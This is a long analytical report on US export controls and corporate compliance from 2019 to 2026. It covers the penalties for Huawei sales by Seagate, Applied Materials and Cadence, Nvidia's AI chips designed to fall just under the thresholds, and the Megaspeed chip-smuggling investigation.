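On taking office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google still did not restore TikTok until February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had sent them letters about their liability, according to Brookings. Jacobin's *Big Tech Quietly Demanded Immunity for Working With TikTok* (2026) reports that the companies had privately asked for such assurances, much as the telegraph companies had in 1947.

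The letters became public in July 2025 through a freedom of information request. Lawfare lists ten recipients, including Amazon, Microsoft and T-Mobile. The Justice Department told them they had not violated the law during the pause, and in many of the letters it "irrevocably" gave up any claims against them. Bondi argued that the law could not limit the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs.

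Rozenshtein (2025) rejects this argument in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*. Congress has its own constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce, and the statute allowed only one 90-day extension, which required the president to certify to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump never made that certification. Rozenshtein also thinks the letters would probably not bind a later administration. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a new president could still sue in 2029 over what the companies did in early 2025.

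Trump extended the pause several times. On January 22, 2026, a day before the last extension ran out, TikTok transferred its American business to a joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to Schulze's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). That is just under the statute's ownership threshold, which covers an app if an owner from a hostile country holds 20% or more.

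## Sales to Huawei and Chinese chipmakers, 2019 to 2026

### The Huawei listing and the 25% threshold

On May 16, 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List. American suppliers had sold Huawei about $11 billion of components the year before. Many stopped shipping immediately, including Micron, a memory-chip maker that had recently earned about 13% of its revenue from Huawei. Micron said the halt cost it about $200 million in sales in the two weeks between the listing and the end of its financial quarter.

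By late June, Micron and the processor maker Intel had resumed some shipments after concluding that the listing covered only part of what they sold. US export controls depend more on where a product comes from than on who sells it. They cover anything made in the United States or shipped from it. They usually cover a foreign-made product only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of it, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). If a $10 memory chip that Micron made in Singapore contained $2 of controlled American content, or 20%, Micron could sell it to Huawei without a licence.

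The companies followed the letter of the ban and did not hide the sales. Micron's chief executive told investors that sales had resumed, and Intel's chief executive confirmed the following month that Intel had also resumed sales. The New York Times reported that officials knew of the sales and disagreed about them. Some thought the sales undermined the ban, while others were glad that the ban would do less harm to American companies.

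### The foreign direct product rule

In May 2020 the Commerce Department restricted foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed, if the factory used American technology. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August the department restricted those too.

The foreign direct product rule applies to products based on how they are made, regardless of what they contain. Under the August version, described in BIS (2023), a seller needs a licence if the product comes from a plant, or a major piece of plant equipment, that is itself the product of certain American technology or software, and the seller knows that a listed Huawei company is involved in the transaction. Almost every advanced chip factory used American machines, so even a chip with no American parts now needed a licence.

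The rule worked quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped taking new orders from Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, or nearly $5 billion. Taiwan's government did not add Huawei to its export control list until June 2025, so TSMC gave up this business to obey a foreign government, because it could not run its factories without American equipment. Micron stopped selling to Huawei in September 2020. Intel obtained a licence to keep selling laptop processors to Huawei, but the Commerce Department revoked the licence in 2024. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

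### Seagate and its rivals

The August 2020 rule also applied to hard disk drives. Only three companies made them: Seagate and Western Digital, which are American, and Toshiba, the Japanese group that Congress had punished over its subsidiary's sales to the Soviet Union. Western Digital and Toshiba soon said publicly that they had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate announced in September that it would continue. By the end of September 2021, it had sold Huawei 7.4 million drives for $1.1 billion, roughly 9% of its revenue.

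Seagate gained when its rivals withdrew, because Huawei had nowhere else to buy drives. According to BIS, Seagate signed a three-year cooperation agreement with Huawei and, in March 2021, a contract for more than 5 million drives. It also extended Huawei over $1 billion in credit, which let Huawei buy more drives. The 2020 rule was unclear enough for one company to claim an exemption and take the whole market, whereas the 1942 order stopped every American carmaker at once.

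BIS and Seagate disagreed about how much of the manufacturing process the rule covered. According to BIS's charging letter, Seagate had considered only the equipment used in the last stage of production. BIS said a company had to examine the entire process, including the machines that made and tested the parts. In October 2022 Seagate was still arguing publicly that its drives were outside US export controls. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) calls the rule complex and the Seagate case one of the first major attempts to enforce it.

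Seagate settled in April 2023 for $300 million, the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history. It admitted the conduct, but its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed at the time that it was complying, TechYes reported. Seagate could pay $15 million a quarter over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales, which puts the profit below $150 million. The law would have allowed a penalty of about $2.2 billion.

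Mosley's defence is believable up to a point, since a company that knew it was breaking the law would be unlikely to have announced the sales to investors. But Seagate had a strong warning that it might be wrong, because two competitors with the same commercial interest in Huawei had read the same rule and stopped selling. The comparison is not exact, as the three companies may have used different equipment, but Seagate could have asked BIS for an opinion before it sold a billion dollars' worth of drives. It probably believed its reading was defensible and chose not to find out whether BIS agreed.

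### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Applied Materials believed it could use the 25% threshold for ion implanters that it had begun building in Massachusetts. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Until September 2020, the company shipped the implanters' main modules directly to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

In spring 2020 Applied Materials' trade compliance group expected new restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Massachusetts would partly build modules and send them, with nearly all the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. Workers there would finish and test most of them and ship them to China. On September 25, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence for these sales. The next day a manager wrote that the company had to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

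Applied Materials estimated that its ion implanter business with SMIC was worth $112 million to $150 million a year, and that losing SMIC altogether would cost more than $1 billion a year. It applied for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts, but BIS was slow to decide, and in January 2021 a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. Applied Materials began shipping through Korea in March. By June 2022 it had made 54 shipments and attempted two more, together worth $126 million.

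The company's senior leaders knew about the Korean route, supported it, and had advice that it was legal. The trade compliance group believed that enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the machines into foreign products. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block if a machine passed a checklist that gave great weight to hours of labour in Korea. BIS rejected this test, noting that labour has no bearing on the 25% threshold. The threshold applies only to foreign-made products, and a machine begun in Massachusetts and finished in Korea with parts from Massachusetts was still a US product.

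BIS described the company's view as a misunderstanding. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action, according to a company statement relayed by TrendForce. Both facts support the company's claim that it made a mistake. But Applied Materials stood to gain from the mistake, and it set up the process for a single customer, only after it expected restrictions on that customer. It was also asking BIS for permission to send SMIC the same kind of machine by another route, so it had an obvious opportunity to ask about Korea. No such question appears in BIS's order.

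Federal prosecutors subpoenaed the company in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment. The $252 million settlement, about 1% of the company's annual revenue, came in February 2026, nearly five years after the first shipment. BIS (2026) said that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked at the company.

### Cadence and the customer with two names

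Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid their customer's identity. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it built supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told employees the same day that sales to the university now needed a licence. The Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university, using the name Central South CAD Center for it.

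The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* quotes some of the employees' messages. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". In 2019 one employee told another to recall a weekly email about customers and send a version that did not mention the Chinese army. Employees installed Cadence's hardware on the university's campus, so they must have known the Center was connected to the university.

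The sales totaled $45.3 million over five years, according to BIS (2025). At about $9 million a year, they never made up much more than half a percent of Cadence's revenue. The company therefore had little reason to take the risk, but the subsidiary's sales staff earned commissions and had quotas to meet. They could gain more from a sale than they would lose from a penalty, because the company would pay the penalty.

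The concealment does not fully excuse Cadence's headquarters. Cadence stopped selling to the Center in September 2020 because of the Center's links to the university. The next month it agreed to transfer the Center's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with close ties to both the Center and the university. By then, the Justice Department says, Cadence knew that its earlier exports had gone to the university. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, a month after BIS subpoenaed its records on China.

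Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025, ten years after the sales began. It paid more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about three times the value of the exports. Prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperating because it had not volunteered relevant messages or arranged interviews with some employees in China. Cadence said it had since greatly improved its compliance programme, according to EE Times' *Cadence Found Guilty of Illegally Supplying China Military* (2025).

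### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) inside Huawei's 910B AI processor. Huawei had apparently ordered it through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to China, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

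The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the quantity at more than two million dies, enough for Huawei to make about a million of its newer 910C processors. The House Select Committee on China (2025) estimated nearly three million dies. Either quantity would make this breach far more important for AI than the sales by Seagate or Cadence, because Chinese factories could not make comparable dies in such numbers.

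TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Sophgo denied any connection with the matter, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. TSMC's defence is that it manufactures what customers design and cannot see who will use the chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts this but points to a warning sign. The design had tens of billions of transistors and must have been very expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known company linked to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware.

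Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The legal maximum is twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion penalty would imply dies worth at least $500 million. TSMC had given up about ten times that much in annual Huawei revenue in 2020, so its management is unlikely to have knowingly taken the business back through an intermediary. Carelessness is a better explanation, since TSMC had little commercial reason to question a large order.

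The US government does not appear to have fined TSMC. In February 2026 BIS called Applied Materials' $252 million penalty its second-highest ever, after Seagate's $300 million, so it could not have collected $1 billion from TSMC by then. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren still cited the April 2025 report of a possible fine.

The government instead responded with a rule that, since January 2025, has required chip manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they carry out specified checks on the customer and design. But in May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader rule on AI chip exports. Warren argued that this had removed the licence requirement on which the manufacturers' duty depended. Two other senators, a Republican and a Democrat, also asked BIS to stop Chinese companies from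 ordering chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (Nellis, 2026).

In November 2026 BIS restored some of the licence requirements and gave manufacturers fewer ways to show that a chip is exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Manufacturers can no longer rely on a customer's own figures for a chip's performance. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026). The pause threatened supplies of older chips for phones, televisions and cars. A manufacturer that cannot tell which orders are forbidden may refuse many legal ones, much as Anthropic shut out all its customers because it could not identify foreigners.

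### ASML and the Dutch government

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed it to sell one, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer widely reported to be SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration had looked for a way to block the sale directly, but that the machine's American content was below the 25% threshold for doing so. American officials therefore pressed the Dutch government, which did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019. ASML has never shipped such a machine to China.

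After more American pressure, the Netherlands required licences from September 2023 for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology. It then partly revoked a licence it had granted for shipments that year. ASML obeyed but protested. Its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, argued that the company had already made sacrifices while American toolmakers earned a larger share of their revenue from China.

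ASML gave up sales of its most advanced machines to China, but its total sales there still rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. Chinese chipmakers bought machines that the rules did not cover, and hurried to buy others before new rules took effect. These purchases made compliance much cheaper for ASML than the wording of the restrictions would suggest.

In October 2023 the United States also claimed direct authority over some of ASML's older machines by extending its export rules to those with any American content when sold to certain advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines. ASML said this would simplify matters because it could now apply to its home government. The Dutch decision also settled whether a Dutch company had to obey an American rule about these machines, which were made in the Netherlands.

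### Intent and penalties

The American rules also applied to German companies. In June 2026 the engineering group Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty over $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*). Its penalty was much smaller relative to the sales involved than the penalties for Applied Materials and Cadence.

| Company | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales | Time from first sale to settlement |
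|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | Under three years |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | About six years |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | Nearly five years |
| Cadence | $45 million | Over $140 million | Over 300% | About ten years |

Cadence deserved the harshest treatment, because its employees knew the customer was forbidden and disguised its identity. The gap between Seagate and Applied Materials is harder to justify. Both misread a rule in their own favour and were open about it internally, and Seagate also announced its sales publicly. Yet Applied Materials' penalty was more than seven times as large per dollar of sales. BIS may have become stricter between 2023 and 2026, but that would not explain why Bosch's penalty, which came four months after Applied Materials', was proportionally a quarter as large.

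Such differences make it hard for a company to predict what a doubtful interpretation of the export rules will cost. The safer course is to apply for a licence and stop selling until BIS answers. Western Digital did this with Huawei, and Seagate took over its sales. Applied Materials feared losing sales in the same way while its licence applications for SMIC were pending, and it shipped through Korea rather than wait.

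## Nvidia and the limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

### Slower links for China

The limits on products from Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the world's AI chips, were mostly numerical. That left Nvidia less to interpret than Seagate and Applied Materials, which got into trouble over how to read complicated rules. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the new H100. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. On October 7 the Commerce Department issued a regulation with similar limits for every chip company.

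Under the October rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a computing speed score of 4,800. The department calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. The second threshold was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 reached exactly.

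By November Nvidia was selling China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100, but it fell below the second threshold, so it needed no licence. Nvidia said openly that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

The slower links mattered because the thousands of chips that train a large AI model constantly exchange results. Suppose a training job takes 100 hours, of which the chips spend 90 calculating and 10 exchanging data. Cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second increases the exchange time to 15 hours and the whole job to 105. Programmers can reduce this delay by having the chips exchange data while they calculate.

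In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, which scored about 15,800, more than three times the computing limit. It cut the speed of the chip's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and called the result the H800. In the same example, the job would take 112.5 hours on H800s. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips. The slower links therefore required some extra effort and computing power from Chinese developers, but didn't keep them from training advanced models.

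In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year.

### The H20 and Raimondo's warning

On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link threshold. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China, which stopped sales of the A800 and the H800. The department also restricted some slower chips based on their "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise, a buyer could have matched a large chip by combining several small ones. The rule also covered sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were.

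Nvidia responded with the H20. The rules restricted chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368, just below the first rule's minimum score, and had a density of about 2.9, just below the second rule's minimum density.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo objected to this kind of design in December 2023. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, just not the most powerful ones. Nvidia could reasonably conclude that the H20 was acceptable, and it sold the chip openly for more than a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast $12 billion in H20 sales for 2024. Nvidia's total revenue from China was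 $17.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, about 13% of its worldwide revenue.

The H20 was slow at calculating but had fast memory, and the 2023 thresholds did not measure memory speed. A chip running a finished model has to read the model from memory repeatedly, so memory often limits its speed more than calculation does. The H20 could read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. It was therefore poor for training models but good for answering users' questions.

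### A charge of billions and a share for the government

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 to China. It said it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use, but it reused some of the materials and recorded $4.5 billion. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

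In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the agreement into effect. Little money was involved in the end. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and sales came to only about $50 million in the following quarter, so the government's 15% share would have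 been about $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Nvidia could not send China more than half as many as it sold to American customers. The government's share was now 25%, collected as a tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China, which avoided the ban on export taxes.

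Reuters had reported that Chinese companies wanted more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. By late February 2026 Nvidia had licences for small quantities but no revenue from them, and it did not know whether China would let the chips in.

| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
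| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | About 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | About 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

### Did Nvidia follow the rules or defeat them?

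Nvidia's defenders say that a threshold permits the sale of any chip below it. The government chose the numbers and could have banned all AI chips. Nvidia announced its modified products, so officials had the chance to object. They argue that if companies also had to obey a rule's unwritten purpose, they would have to guess what officials wanted, and Chinese customers would turn to Huawei. Nvidia adds that its sales abroad pay for research that keeps American chips ahead.

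Critics reply that the 2022 rule was supposed to keep China from training advanced AI with American chips, and that the A800 and H800 were nearly as good for this as the chips they replaced. The Commerce Department evidently agreed, since it restricted both a year later.

Nvidia complied with the letter of the law, as its defenders say. Netscape had done much the same when it exported a browser with 40-bit keys, and unlike Seagate, Nvidia did not need a doubtful reading of the rule. But Nvidia could slow the links on an existing chip in a few months, while the department took a year to replace its first threshold and another 18 months to restrict the H20. The early limits therefore did little to slow China down while they were in force, as critics say.

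It is harder to say that Nvidia defeated the government's purpose after 2023, because that purpose changed. Raimondo wanted to keep chips as powerful as the H100 out of China, but the Trump administration offered to license the H200, which is slightly better. The H200 has nearly seven times the computing score of the H20, which the same administration had restricted nine months earlier.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

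Chips above the thresholds reached China anyway. Typically, a company in a permitted country buys servers legally and someone then diverts them. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the government restricted the H20.

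Prosecutions give only a minimum estimate of chip smuggling. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The indictment in one Florida case covers conduct from September 2023 to November 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. If the allegations are true, the group operated for about two years before the arrests.

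For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that smuggling was a problem. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the systems were too big and heavy to smuggle. Nobody outside the company had good enough data to prove him wrong, and the wide range of the 2024 estimate shows how little anyone knew.

### Megaspeed

The most important case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Megaspeed executive Alice Huang to a new Singaporean holding company. Three weeks before the transfer, the Commerce Department had begun to restrict sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that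 Megaspeed then had no customers, no experience of running data centres and $5.7 million in cash. It later obtained a large commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing.

Between June 2024 and February 2026, Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Megaspeed paid about $45,000 for each of Nvidia's newest chips, so that sum would buy more than 100,000 of them.

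Megaspeed's own records list a larger total, $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. The two totals measure different things, because the 110 internal contract approvals Reuters saw include customer deposits and changes to earlier agreements, and some may never have led to a delivery. One entry records the return to Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, of a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems. Another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems.

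Such contracts do not prove smuggling. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) points out that the records do not identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also lawfully rent computing power from a data centre abroad. Investigators therefore have to establish whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, and whether it was really a Chinese company with a Singaporean address. If it was Chinese, suppliers needed a licence even for chips that stayed in Malaysia.

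The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, by then its chief executive. Cadence had similarly dropped a Chinese customer a month after a subpoena. In both cases an inquiry seems to have prompted the company to act on risks it could have noticed earlier.

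Nvidia says it has banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, apart from replacement parts that the Commerce Department allowed. But in November 2025 Megaspeed still received $787 million worth of GB300 chips, at least 17,544 of them, according to Malaysian import data described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

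Both claims can be true, because Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, which resell them. One supplier was Aivres, a Californian company linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US rules did not stop Chinese-owned firms inside the United States from buying AI chips, so Nvidia's customers could supply Aivres without a licence. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions an $804 million GB300 order from an Inspur-linked supplier. The order is close in value to the November imports, but no public document connects the two.

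Nvidia's records were also unreliable. Bloomberg found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. In November 2025 Nvidia said its checks had found all of Megaspeed's hardware where it should be, and in December it said it had checked more warehouses. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Poor bookkeeping could explain these discrepancies, but they make Nvidia's assurances hard to rely on.

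Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's police investigated possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia and concluded in February 2026 that they lacked evidence of an offence by Alice Huang. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company.

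The Commerce Department's addition of Megaspeed to the Entity List became public on November 23, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department also listed Apex, and Alibaba responded that Apex had never broken US export rules. The Megaspeed listing came about 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. A listing in June 2025 would have bound every supplier instead of only Nvidia.

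### Limits on the investigators

In late summer 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, and asked whether the bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. In August Teter also emailed the agents on the Megaspeed case, saying Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said Kessler told the agents to keep handling the case according to the rules. But weeks after Teter's call, investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler and, separately, not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. The department has not said who gave the instruction about contact with Nvidia, or whether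 either instruction slowed the case.

The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over. Officials told The New York Times that the government moved the case because Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might have compromised it, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). In their joint statement, the departments mention none of this and describe the transfer as the next step after the inspection in Singapore. Their account is plausible because prosecutors normally lead criminal cases, but they do not deny in the statement that the instructions existed.

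Nvidia says Teter called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. A company's lawyer may properly do all of that, and the timing does not prove that the call caused the restrictions. It is still unusual for investigators to need a political appointee's approval before speaking to the company that holds most of the evidence.

Other cases besides Megaspeed may have been affected. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips almost stopped in 2025. Commerce investigators grew so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI, according to CBS. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false" (Charky-Chami, 2026, *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling*). If the investigators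 are right, Nvidia's customers had less reason to fear a penalty in 2025, when the government was also negotiating for a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026.

Huang told the committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, a claim he had long disputed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had learned of the government's inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia therefore continued to sell to Megaspeed for at least five months after its chief executive knew that Megaspeed was under investigation. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he explained the eventual ban by saying Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's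 inspectors look at "some of the boxes".

Huang denied that he had lied when he said there was no evidence of diversion, saying he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he also denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China".

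That wording matters because export law uses a broader test. Under BIS's regulations, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true, and officials can infer this awareness when the seller deliberately avoids finding out. A sincere belief in Megaspeed's honesty would not necessarily protect Nvidia if its staff had ignored strong warning signs. No public evidence shows that they did so deliberately. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors are treating the company as a witness rather than a target (The Jerusalem Post, *US Justice Department send subpoenas to Nvidia for help with probe*, 2026).

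Huang did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers this the most important unanswered question and says the hearings are evidence of "a massive compliance failure". Huang answered that Nvidia cannot control its products after it sells them and that no company can stop smuggling alone. This is partly true, but Nvidia chose which cloud providers to certify, and Megaspeed was still an official partner in November 2026, well over a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

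Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia has also deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps locate its chips. The new staff could make a difference if they have the power to stop a sale, but Huang did not say in his statement whether they do.

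### New rules and pending bills

The Commerce Department's rule of November 16, 2026, which also restricted remote access to chips, requires a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Under this rule, Megaspeed would have needed a licence to receive AI chips at a Singaporean address. The requirement also moves part of the screening from the seller to the government, but it delays honest buyers in those countries.

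McGuire expects Congress to pass several measures by the end of 2026. One is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. An earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would also have let Congress block individual sales of AI chips, as it can with weapons. A fixed ban would stop an administration from allowing sales in return for revenue and give companies a rule that an administration could not change by letter. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would extend the restrictions on ASML to all its immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type that China can still buy.

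The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and would require sellers to report suspected diversion. One method is to time a chip's reply to a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia described its own location software in December 2025 but made installation optional, and smugglers would presumably not install it. Even if verification were compulsory, as the bill proposes, a customer in China could remotely use a chip in Malaysia that passed the location check, so the government would still depend on data centre operators to report who their customers are.

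## Chinese AI companies and Beijing's instructions, 2023 to 2026

By early 2026 Nvidia needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments to sell an H200 in China, and the Chinese government was harder to persuade. Beijing was telling Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek which chips they should not buy, so obeying left them with less computing power, whereas companies that obey American export controls lose sales.

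### How Beijing instructs AI companies

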